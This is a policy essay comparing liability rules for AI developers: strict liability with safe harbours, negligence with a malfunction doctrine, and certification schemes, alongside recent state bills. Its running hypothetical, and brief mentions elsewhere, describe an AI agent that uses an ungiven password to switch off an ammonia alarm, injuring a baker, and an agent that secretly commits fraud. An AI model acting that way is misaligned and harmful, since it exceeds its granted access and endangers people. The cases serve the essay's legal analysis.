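Suppose a hospital buys a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a doctor to check. It is better than most radiologists, so it isn't weak, but it is narrow and passive. Its developer trained it from scratch with 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold, and can claim the first safe harbour by estimating the computation used. If the program missed a patient's tumour, the patient would have to prove negligence. The program belongs in RT-1, so a regulator might still ask for a safety case before hospitals could use it.

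Suppose the agent that injured the baker was trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, does software and engineering work about as well as an expert, accepts almost any office task, and runs for hours without asking anyone. Because it is not small, weak, narrow or passive, its developer can escape strict liability only by showing that it is safe and controllable.

The developer might submit test results and evidence of a hard block on safety alarms. But if it estimated the expected harm at $10 million a year, an auditor could hardly call that negligible. Aguirre doesn't say what figure would count as negligible. If the auditor approved the case anyway, the baker would have to prove negligence and might well lose. If the auditor refused, or the developer never applied, she could collect her $400,000 from the developer or from a company that hosted the model. The warehouse, as an end user, would be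 liable only for its own carelessness.

The developer could instead redesign the agent to propose each step and wait for an engineer to carry it out. The developer could then argue that the system is passive. An engineer would probably have rejected a plan to switch off an ammonia alarm. Aguirre hopes for this kind of change because he wants companies to build capable tools rather than independent agents.

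Once the tiers became law, however, the agent would be in RT-3, and the developer couldn't legally release it without a safety case. Aguirre expects compliance with regulation to become the safe harbour at that point. Strict liability would therefore matter most in the years before regulation arrives, and afterwards would mainly affect companies that broke the rules.

### Why the developer should have to prove safety

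In a negligence case, uncertainty about how a model works helps the developer, because the claimant has the burden of proof. Aguirre's proposal reverses this by keeping a powerful agent under strict liability unless someone can show that it is controllable. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, argues that fault will be hard to trace because AI systems are complex, nobody understands how they work, and many companies may have helped build them. That difficulty is a good reason to put the burden on the developer, which at least chose to build the system and can run more tests on it.

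The safe harbours also give developers a reason to keep records and disclose them. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating its own risks, but a developer that wants an approved safety case has to investigate them and show an auditor the results. The incentive is much weaker for a developer that expects its safety case to be rejected, because it can skip the application, accept strict liability and avoid writing anything down.

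Aguirre also argues that a legislature could tighten liability faster than it could pass detailed regulation. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Developers are already liable for some of the harm they cause, so a legislature could make that liability stricter for the most dangerous systems straight away, and let companies, nonprofits and government agencies work out the detailed standards later.

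Strict liability could start at once, but nobody could approve a safety case until an agency existed and had accredited some auditors. Until then, in practice, only small systems would have a safe harbour. A careful developer of a large narrow model might face strict liability for a year or two because there was no office to apply to. Aguirre wants courts to have guidance on cases where a developer hasn't claimed a safe harbour in advance, which might help.

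### Weak, passive and already in use

Aguirre concedes that his categories are points on continuous scales, and "passive" is especially difficult. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody adds a program that carries out its answers. He tries to solve this by asking whether a system would stay passive after modest modification. Read literally, that test means almost no capable general-purpose model would count as passive, since adding such a program is a modest modification. Ramakrishnan describes the same foundation models working as chatbots, tools and agents.

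A more precise measure may be possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator, who makes the plans, to an observer, who can only switch the agent off. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent can act. To find that level, testers would give the agent tasks with no human help, then add help in steps until it succeeded. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever it gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new setting.

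A legislature could use a scale like this and classify the lowest one or two levels as passive. It should be careful about the fourth level, where the user approves important actions, because people may click "approve" without reading. The essay notes that an agent that needs one simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

A worse problem with the safe harbour for weak systems is that incompetence also causes accidents. An expert refrigeration engineer wouldn't have switched off the ventilation fan. If the baker showed that the agent was bad at refrigeration, she might help the developer prove that it was weak and escape strict liability. Aguirre also measures weakness by the tasks a system is *intended* for, but he sets his tiers by the tasks it does *best*. A developer could market an expert programming agent for building maintenance, at which it is mediocre, and claim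 the safe harbour.

Narrow systems aren't reliably safe either. Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but his liability rule makes no such exception. Victims of a pandemic that began with that system's advice would therefore have to prove negligence.

The strict category may already include ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. To be included, an agent had to work with little supervision and adapt to new tasks, so these agents roughly met the criteria of autonomy and generality. It is less clear whether they were intelligent enough, but Aguirre thought in March 2025 that OpenAI's o3, with the right tools, might already match experts in mathematics and programming, and models have improved a good deal since then.

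The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 13 of the 30 agents it covers showed frontier levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30. Some companies may have good evidence that they haven't published, but many would probably have no safety case ready when the law took effect.

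Aguirre might answer that this is the reason for having the law. But a rule meant to stop companies from building a dangerous new kind of system is much harder to pass if it also covers agents that people use at work. Scherer tries to avoid the problem by presumptively exempting programs that were in commercial operation twelve months before enactment, though the agency he proposes could still review them. Today that exemption would protect some of the agents that worry supporters of strict liability.

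### When the approval is wrong

The most serious objection is that a safety case could persuade the auditor and still be wrong. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) raised this objection to SB-1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill excused a developer from its main duties if the developer could reasonably rule out certain dangerous abilities in its model. Weil worried that a developer could reach a "reasonable, but erroneous" conclusion and escape liability under the bill, although nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliable.

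Suppose the agent's true expected harm is $10 million a year, but an auditor accepts an estimate close to zero. The developer could spend $2 million on research into a new safety method that would halve the harm. Under strict liability, the research would save the developer $5 million a year on average. Under a safe harbour, it would save almost nothing once the auditor had approved the agent, because a court will rarely call a company careless for not using a method that nobody had invented. The safe harbour therefore encourages developers to focus on satisfying the auditor, when Weil wants them to work out what would make their systems safe.

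Aguirre's scheme improves on the Californian bill in one way, by requiring somebody other than the developer to approve the conclusion. The developer also remains liable for negligence, so an approval wouldn't protect it if it had hidden a bad test result. But the victims bear the loss from an honest mistake. Scherer's agency would have to publish a report whenever a claimant won a negligence suit over the design of a certified system, much as American investigators do after a plane crash. The report might prevent a second mistake, but an honest error in certification might never lead to a successful suit, and so might never trigger a report. Neither writer explains what happens to an approval after an accident has proved it wrong.

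The effect of exempting systems that have been proved safe depends on how well auditors can check safety cases. If they can rarely confirm that a general-purpose agent is safe, they should approve very few, and in practice the scheme would be close to plain strict liability for the most capable systems. If they approve many, the strength of the deterrent depends on how accurate their judgements are.

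Aguirre doesn't think liability is enough on its own. He writes that it is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public, and wants AI regulators with real power, like those for aviation and medicines. Scherer also accepts that if AI poses a truly catastrophic risk, the law might have to forbid the sale of unapproved AI, as it does with drugs.

The Future of Life Institute's recent bills have moved away from Aguirre's safe harbours. The ARCH Act keeps versions of only two. It covers only companies that have carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, and it excludes models built and used for a single well-defined task. Under the product liability bill, summarised in the institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider safety protocols and testing before deployment, among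 other factors. Good tests would help the developer's defence, but the court would decide how much they counted, and only after someone had been hurt.

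## The case for negligence with compulsory oversight

Ramakrishnan agrees with supporters of strict liability that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. His article cites OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. But he would keep negligence as the main liability rule for developers, with some changes that help victims, and he wants the law to require independent oversight before anyone gets hurt.

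### Benefits the developer isn't paid for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns externalised benefits, which are gains to people who don't pay the developer for them. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but is paid for only some of the good, so it may lose money by offering an ability that does much more good than harm. He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones, because a technology with so many uses is especially likely to benefit people who never pay its maker.

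One of his examples is a chatbot that gets questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good answers save users $5 million a year by preventing overdoses and needless trips to the doctor, but one person uses the information to harm himself, causing a $2 million loss. The developer earns $100,000 from answering. The answers do a net $3 million of good, but under strict liability the developer loses $1.9 million after revenue, so it would do better to train the chatbot to refuse. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unreasonable, which it probably wasn't here.

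Medical diagnosis raises the same difficulty. If a chatbot invents plainly false information and a patient dies, Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should perhaps pay without proof of fault. But a chatbot can also suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out wrong, as good doctors sometimes do. A developer that had to pay for every such death might stop offering diagnosis or sell only to businesses.

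His other main example is software that helps both defenders and attackers. A model that finds flaws in code can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. If a developer publishes such a model and defenders use it more than attackers do, computers in general become safer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for attacks carried out with the model but earns nothing for the attacks it prevents. In 2024 the American government's cybersecurity agency described a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools did more good than harm. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the same is true of AI models.

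Developers can sometimes keep most of a model's benefit and avoid much of its risk by limiting who can use it at first. Anthropic initially gave one powerful model only to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had access. Strict liability would also encourage such releases, so the example is somewhat weaker support for negligence.

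The objection also applies more to some proposals than to others. Aguirre's statute has no threshold of harm, so the developer of a highly autonomous and capable system would have to worry about every answer on dosage. The ARCH Act covers only catastrophes, so a developer could mostly ignore dosage questions unless deaths linked to its models approached a hundred in a year. The developer couldn't ignore the software example, because the Act counts significant disruption of critical infrastructure as a catastrophe.

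### Paying for the benefits separately

An old reply is that an activity that can't pay for the damage it does ought to stop. An English judge said roughly this in 1880, in a case about a dangerous machine. Ramakrishnan answers that real markets don't reliably work this way, and that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market even though they did far more good than harm.

Economists' better reply is to make developers pay for the harm they cause and reward them separately for the good. Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law at Harvard, regards strict liability combined with subsidies as the right response in principle. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit others, and notes that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies. Weil argues that letting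 developers off the cost of accidents is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one. He adds that developers may be able to cut the risk a great deal without giving up much of the benefit, in which case strict liability would mostly push them to do so.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would solve the problem. Suppose the government pays the developer $10 million a year because its chatbot is useful. The developer receives the money whether or not the chatbot answers medical questions, so it still saves $1.9 million by refusing. To change that decision, the government would have to pay specifically for medical answers, and then set prices for thousands of other kinds. He thinks no legislature is likely to try, and that a court choosing a liability rule shouldn't assume one will.

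This answer is good for everyday questions to a chatbot but less convincing for security work, where many companies already make targeted payments to people who report flaws in their software.

The size of the benefits that developers aren't paid for is also unclear. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. Customers who value frank medical answers will pay for them, and they may leave a chatbot that refuses too often. The real gap between what the answers are worth and what the developer earns may therefore be much smaller than the gap between $5 million and $100,000. The case for negligence is strongest where the people who benefit aren't customers, as when a repaired program protects millions of strangers.

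Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, gives a separate reason to worry about the cost of strict liability. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer must insure against the same injuries, the public pays for cover twice, the second time through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. But the argument applies more to customers than to strangers. The baker injured by the ammonia leak never bought the agent, so she wouldn't pay its higher price directly.

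### A rule limited to dangerous abilities

Supporters of strict liability can avoid many of these objections by applying it only to harm from abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Harm from useful abilities that criminals occasionally exploit, like sending large numbers of emails, would stay under negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks even this narrower rule is a mistake.

Two of his objections concern what courts can do with existing law. One is that judges are reluctant to apply the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to sellers, such as dynamite sellers. In a 1985 case about a gun maker, Oregon's highest court said that the danger must be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. The Restatement (Third) takes the same view of gun sales. A developer whose customer uses a model to attack a power station could rely on these authorities, but they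 wouldn't help a developer whose own agents had escaped from a test.

The other is the requirement in the Restatement (Third) that the activity be uncommon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match his company's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that as more developers build such models, the activity will become harder to call uncommon.

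This seems the weaker of the two objections. Even thirty companies training frontier models would be a tiny part of the population, and Weil thinks the enormous computing power required keeps training out of common usage for now. *Running* a dangerous model could become common much sooner if people can download one. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, since it exempts dangerous activities such as hunting, construction and natural gas transmission merely because they are common.

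A legislature could ignore both doctrines, but it would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares three: carrying out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure autonomously, finding weaknesses in sophisticated code, and finding them only in simple code. The first is an obvious candidate for strict liability and the third is not, but he sees no principled place to draw the line between them. The abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do, which courts already consider in negligence cases. Courts can also consider the reasons for releasing a model. If attackers already have models of similar strength, publishing a good one for defenders may be the responsible choice, and he thinks there would then be little reason to impose strict liability.

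The boundary problem is real, but legislatures often draw rough lines, such as speed limits. The ARCH Act avoids much of the difficulty by making liability depend on how much harm has occurred. It also requires that the model be capable of causing a catastrophe, which courts can usually decide easily after the model has caused one. Its thresholds are arbitrary in other ways, but courts can apply them.

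### Letting a jury infer carelessness from a malfunction

Under negligence, victims must still prove carelessness from evidence that the developer holds. Ramakrishnan doesn't think victims of shocking behaviour by a model will usually fail, because lawyers with enough time and money can probably find proof. But the expense lowers the settlement victims can expect and may stop some from suing. Independent experts may also be hard to find, because many specialists used to work for the frontier developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

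His remedy adapts an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because somebody was careless. He wants courts to adopt a similar rule for AI, which he calls the behavioral malfunction doctrine. Normally a judge dismisses a negligence claim if the claimant has no evidence that the defendant was careless. Under his rule, proof that the model clearly malfunctioned would be enough evidence to reach the jury, which could then find for the claimant without hearing from any expert. The jury could also believe the developer's account of its precautions and find for the developer. He mentions a stronger version, in which the claimant wins unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care.

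Courts would need a way to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it. Or they could ask whether it violated society's clear expectation of safety, or acted against its developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide has malfunctioned by any of these tests. He contrasts this with a chatbot that discusses suicide with a lawyer who says, truthfully, that he is researching AI liability. If the lawyer later uses the information to kill himself, the chatbot has still done what a reasonable user would want, and the developer should not be strictly liable.

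This doctrine would help the baker considerably. The agent used a password nobody had given it and switched off a safety alarm, and a human contractor who did the same might well be prosecuted. The baker could take her case to a jury without first finding the memo in which an engineer described the problem. If the developer had tested thoroughly and never seen such behaviour, it could tell the jury so and might win.

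The doctrine helps only if the developer owed the victim a duty of care, and developers usually owe no such duty for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan would therefore have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud or similar wrongs. He relies partly on a 2023 case in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud on an outsider. The bank knew, or should have known, that the employee was a special risk. He argues that a developer has an even closer connection to the wrongdoer because it made the agent.

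Claimants face a further difficulty, which Weil has used as an argument for strict liability. Under negligence, a claimant must show that the developer skipped a test, that the model later caused an injury, and that the test would have prevented it. The last of these may be impossible to show when nobody understands how the model works. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the carelessness is plain. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard, because the crew had last seen him more than five hours earlier. A federal appeals court awarded full damages without the usual proof that a rescue attempt would have saved him. However, judges don't always relax the requirement, so claimants can't count on it.

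### Whether this is strict liability under another name

Ramakrishnan admits that his doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice. Under the versions that most favour victims, he expects the developer to still have a "meaningful (albeit small)" chance of escaping liability. If juries found the developer liable in 95 of every 100 malfunction cases, it would have almost as much reason to prevent malfunctions as under strict liability.

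The two rules still differ when a model does what its user asks. If a criminal uses a good programming tutor to learn hacking, the tutor hasn't malfunctioned, so the victim must prove that the developer was careless. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay without that proof. His proposal is therefore fairly strict about malfunctions and lenient about misuse, which follows from his argument about benefits. A company gives up little of value by preventing its chatbot from encouraging suicide, but it may give up a lot by preventing it from teaching programming.

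A more serious problem is that inferring carelessness from a malfunction works only if malfunctions usually result from carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks they do, because the developer must have either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk or released the model despite knowing about the risk. Supporters of strict liability believe that even careful developers will have serious malfunctions. If they are right, a malfunction is poor evidence of carelessness, and judges who let juries infer it anyway will be imposing something close to strict liability without admitting it. Ramakrishnan has less reason to resist strict liability for malfunctions if his own view is correct, since it would rarely catch a careful developer. His best answer is that releasing a model with a large risk that nobody can remove may itself be careless.

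In the same article, he says he is open to strict products liability for certain egregious behaviour, partly because it would compensate victims more reliably. But he worries that it wouldn't cover harm from internal use, and that it gives companies less reason than negligence does to be careful about disasters that could bankrupt them.

In 2024 some other critics of strict liability, who were themselves worried about catastrophic AI, proposed reversing the burden of proof from the start, so that a developer would have to show it wasn't at fault, as airlines do after some accidents. They thought it unfair to hold a company liable if it had taken every available precaution, since nobody yet knew how to guarantee a model's behaviour. They also doubted the analogy with blasting, whose dangers are well known, and argued that courts already handle difficult technical evidence, such as evidence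 about chainsaw design.

They argued that strict liability had less than a 15% chance of political success, because governments wanted to win the AI race and experts disagreed about the danger. They noted that even the European Commission had chosen a fault-based rule in its draft AI liability directive. The Commission withdrew that draft in 2025, which suggests that fault-based rules can fail too. The estimate was a guess, though the fault standard in the Senate's AI Agent Accountability Act fits their view of what legislators will accept.

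The same critics cited Weil as accepting that frontier AI would almost certainly fall outside the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. Weil objected that this misstated his view. He had written only that courts were unlikely to reach strict liability by applying existing doctrine mechanically.

### Penalties for failing to investigate

Since fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from looking for risks, Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that a legislature could add to ordinary damages:

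- extra damages if the developer didn't discover and disclose the harmful incident, or didn't take reasonable steps to do so;
- extra damages if it hadn't employed competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically;
- personal liability for its officers and directors if it wrongfully caused a catastrophe and hadn't employed such outsiders;
- fines, extra damages or personal liability if it wrongfully caused a catastrophe after failing to use a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, and the precaution might well have prevented the harm.

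The last of these would give companies a strong reason to copy a new safeguard that a competitor adopted. A company might also hesitate to introduce a safeguard if it expected to face the penalty for dropping it later.

All these penalties apply only after the developer has wrongfully caused harm. A company that never hires an outside evaluator pays nothing if it happens to cause no harm. The extra damages also matter little to a company already bankrupted by ordinary damages, though personal liability might still worry its directors. Ramakrishnan considers the penalties worth exploring but doubts they could overcome the incentive to avoid finding evidence.

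He therefore concludes that oversight has to begin before harm occurs. Most of the people and information needed to understand frontier AI are inside the companies that build it, and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give government officials or independent private experts the power to check that they do so properly. Tort law would remain as a backstop, because regulators may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence.

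He is less definite about what the overseers should do. The possibilities he has described range from a duty to disclose risky activities to the intensive supervision that governments apply to nuclear power. A duty to disclose might have revealed that the baker's agent had taken passwords during trials, but only a regulator with the power to delay a release could have kept the agent out of the warehouse.

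Since 2024 he has become more doubtful about strict liability and much more insistent on regulation. In May 2024 he, van der Merwe and other colleagues suggested that strict liability might be especially valuable where negligence was hard to judge or where a negligence rule discouraged companies from gathering evidence. That September he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet appeared, and he recommended building on tort law instead. In 2026 he wrote that such abilities were now emerging.

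### What happened with cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, reach a similar conclusion about oversight by looking at insurance. Companies facing more liability will buy insurance against it, so liability's effect on safety depends partly on what insurers demand. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. The government hoped that insurers would collect data on attacks, learn which defences worked, and offer lower premiums to companies that used them.

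The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to make computers safer. Most victims had no duty to report an attack unless it exposed personal data, so insurers had poor figures, and attackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry. Insurers mostly judged a customer's security by a long questionnaire, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on better security could expect to pay about the same premium as before.

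Competition made this harder to fix, because an insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection could lose customers to one that didn't. Lawsuits also made it harder to learn from incidents. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the same two scholars explain that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped a claimant. They expect these problems to be worse for AI, where incidents are often hidden and there is even less agreement about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be frequent enough to produce good statistics.

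Their evidence challenges Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance more directly than it supports negligence. A developer facing negligence claims also buys insurance, and its insurer has the same trouble judging the developer's models. But the history supports Ramakrishnan's demand for oversight. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports of AI incidents now, and they approve of California's SB 53 because it concentrates on transparency.

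They also want regulators to experiment with compulsory audits and tests, though they concede that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Insurers may do better with AI than they did with cyberattacks. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are competing to help them price the risks, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI. The post's author, who works for the last of these companies, leaves open whether the checks they encourage will make AI safer or become a formality.

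## The case for certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ramakrishnan would require developers to accept independent oversight. Others would make it voluntary and protect developers that met a recognised safety standard from some or all tort claims. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, has developed the idea in detail. A nonprofit called Fathom has promoted similar bills in several states.

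### Ball's complaint about the courts

Ball thinks tort law lets amateurs overrule specialists. His first Hyperdimensional essay on liability begins with Dewayne Johnson, a Californian school groundskeeper whose hose broke in 2014 and covered him in the weedkiller Roundup. Johnson developed cancer and sued the maker, Monsanto. The Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical an unlikely cause of cancer, but a jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which later rulings cut to $21 million. Ball says everyone would find it absurd if the agency had called the chemical dangerous and a jury had declared it safe.

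Ball's Roundup example is less clear than he suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the weedkiller's main ingredient, as a probable carcinogen in 2015. The jurors had to choose between experts who disagreed. Ball could still reply that jurors are bad at this, and that experts disagree even more about frontier models.

Ball also argues that the system costs everyone a great deal and compensates victims erratically, with a few winning fortunes and most getting nothing. As courts expanded liability in the 1970s and early 1980s, premiums for medical malpractice insurance rose by 30% a year, and some towns removed diving boards from their swimming pools. Ball calls the expansion a failure, but he concedes that nobody can say how many lives it saved, so he is more confident than his evidence justifies.

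He thinks the industry should look for a deal rather than defend the present rules. Software companies have mostly escaped liability by disclaiming it in their contracts with users. He expects AI to end this, perhaps because judges will apply strict liability without any legislature voting on it. The industry could then defeat every bill in all fifty states and still lose in court.

### What developers would get under his proposals

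Ball's second essay sketches two deals. In one, developers accept supervision by a central regulator and receive either a complete safe harbour or firm limits on what they can owe. The regulator could be a government agency like the one that approves medicines, or a private body like FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. In the other deal, the industry or a standards body writes best practices, and a company that follows them is effectively safe from lawsuits. A startup with a better idea could ignore them and rely on its insurance. Ball worries that politics would distort a central regulator's work, and that courts would gradually weaken a safe harbour based on best practices.

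He also suggests a more unusual arrangement, in which AI systems acting for the developer and its customer would negotiate contracts that set who pays for which accidents. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. Developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. A reader objected in a comment that this does little for strangers, who have no contract. Ball would let the contracts provide compensation for third parties and let legislators set minimum terms. The developer and the warehouse would still negotiate over the baker's injuries without her.

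In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published later in 2025, Ball proposed a more specific scheme. The government would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be protected from claims over other people's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The private organisation could withdraw the certificate, and the government could revoke the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

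The protection covers only misuse, so it would not help the developer of the baker's agent, which malfunctioned while the warehouse was using it for its intended purpose. But if a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to show something worse than ordinary carelessness by the developer. Ramakrishnan is also more lenient about misuse than about malfunctions, though he would still let the hospital sue for negligence.

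Ball doesn't expect ordinary lawsuits to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about losses that large. He suggests covering those risks with collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or writing technical standards specifically to prevent catastrophes.

### Frazier and Weil on state law

Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas fellow, thinks a patchwork of state rules would hurt small developers. In 2025 he supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed one as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. In Weil's summary, Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because social norms around AI are still forming. He also doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability consistently.

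Weil replies that disagreement about AI's dangers is a reason to prefer liability, since a court can wait for an actual injury. The same point counts against certification, because a verifier has to decide what is safe enough before anything goes wrong.

He adds that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability gives companies no rules to comply with, so states can't issue conflicting instructions. He is right about instructions, but states could still disagree about whether liability is strict, what caps apply to damages, and who pays a bankrupt company's share. A startup would have to insure against liability under the law of the least favourable state where it did business.

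The two men also disagree about a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, which Weil helped design. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. The user couldn't have known, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would make the developer liable if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the behaviour or could have foreseen it.

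Weil accepts that there is an argument for a single federal liability rule, so Frazier's concern about inconsistent state law could support national strict liability just as easily as protection from lawsuits. The expertise argument supports certification more directly, provided the verifiers know more than a court could learn from expert witnesses.

### How California's shield disappeared

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a nearly complete version of the bargain. The March 2025 text required California's attorney general to approve one or more private certifiers. Each would write its own plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" against injuries and property damage, including specific plans for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not modify it. If a certifier had approved the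 AI system by the time of the injury, the defendant had a complete defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out that this would protect deployers and users as well as developers. The baker could not have recovered anything from either company, even if both had been careless. The analysis also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

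McNerney agreed in April to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. Deployers lost their protection, and a claimant could rebut the presumption with contrary evidence. Anyone suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would rarely decide a case and gave developers very little protection.

The bill stalled that year. In October Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By January 2026 the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the protection. TechNet, a trade association, then objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". This seems to support the argument that companies won't volunteer for certification without legal protection,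 although TechNet had also opposed the bill when it included that protection.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer that passed an audit, the audit is relevant but "not conclusive", so California has enacted verification without the protection from lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the "not conclusive" clause came from amendments agreed in July.

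### The bills in other states

Other states have considered similar schemes, and two of the bills kept a strong shield.

| Bill | Who approves the verifier | Protection for a certified system | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 text | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Superseded |
| California SB 813, final text | Government Operations Agency | None, though a court may consider the audit | Law |
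| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney general | Strong presumption against liability | Not known to have passed |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Commissioner of commerce | Presumption against liability | Not known to have passed |
| Virginia SB 384 | State technology agency, in the original bill | None | Law, but only as a study |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* describes the most detailed exchange of certification for protection from lawsuits. An organisation that wants a licence to verify AI systems must name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure them. It must also keep monitoring a system after approving it. The attorney general can license it for only some of the risks it proposed, and protection applies only if the victim's injury came from a risk that the verifier was licensed to check and did check.

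The presumption covers deployers as well as developers. To defeat it, the victim must prove that the defendant committed misconduct that the bill lists and that this misconduct caused the injury. Both require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally use. The listed misconduct includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly identified risks and failing to make a repair that the verifier ordered, but not ordinary negligence.

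Suppose a licensed verifier had approved the baker's agent for the risk that it would interfere with safety equipment. If the developer's engineers had seen agents take passwords in trials and hadn't told the verifier, the baker could rely on that concealment in a lawsuit. She would still need strong proof that it led to her injury, such as evidence that the verifier would have demanded a hard block on the agent's access to alarms. If the engineers had told the verifier, and the verifier had carelessly dismissed the problem as minor, the developer would probably owe her nothing. If the verifier had checked only for cyberattacks, the developer would probably have no protection, though its lawyers might argue that entering the refrigeration controls with a stolen password was a cyberattack.

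The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) copies most of this scheme but doesn't explain how a victim can overcome the presumption. Judges would have to decide whether any evidence of carelessness was enough, as in California's amended bill, or whether the victim needed proof closer to Ohio's standard. Leaving that question to judges would do little for companies that want predictable rules.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would originally have licensed verifiers without giving the companies they approved any protection from lawsuits. The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed on 13 April only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible, according to Tech Jack Solutions. No state is known to have enacted protection from lawsuits for certified AI.

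### Protection without a certificate

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill that offers AI developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. It covers AI products that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other trained professionals use when serving clients. If a product's error harmed a client, the developer would be immune from civil liability, provided it had met certain conditions.

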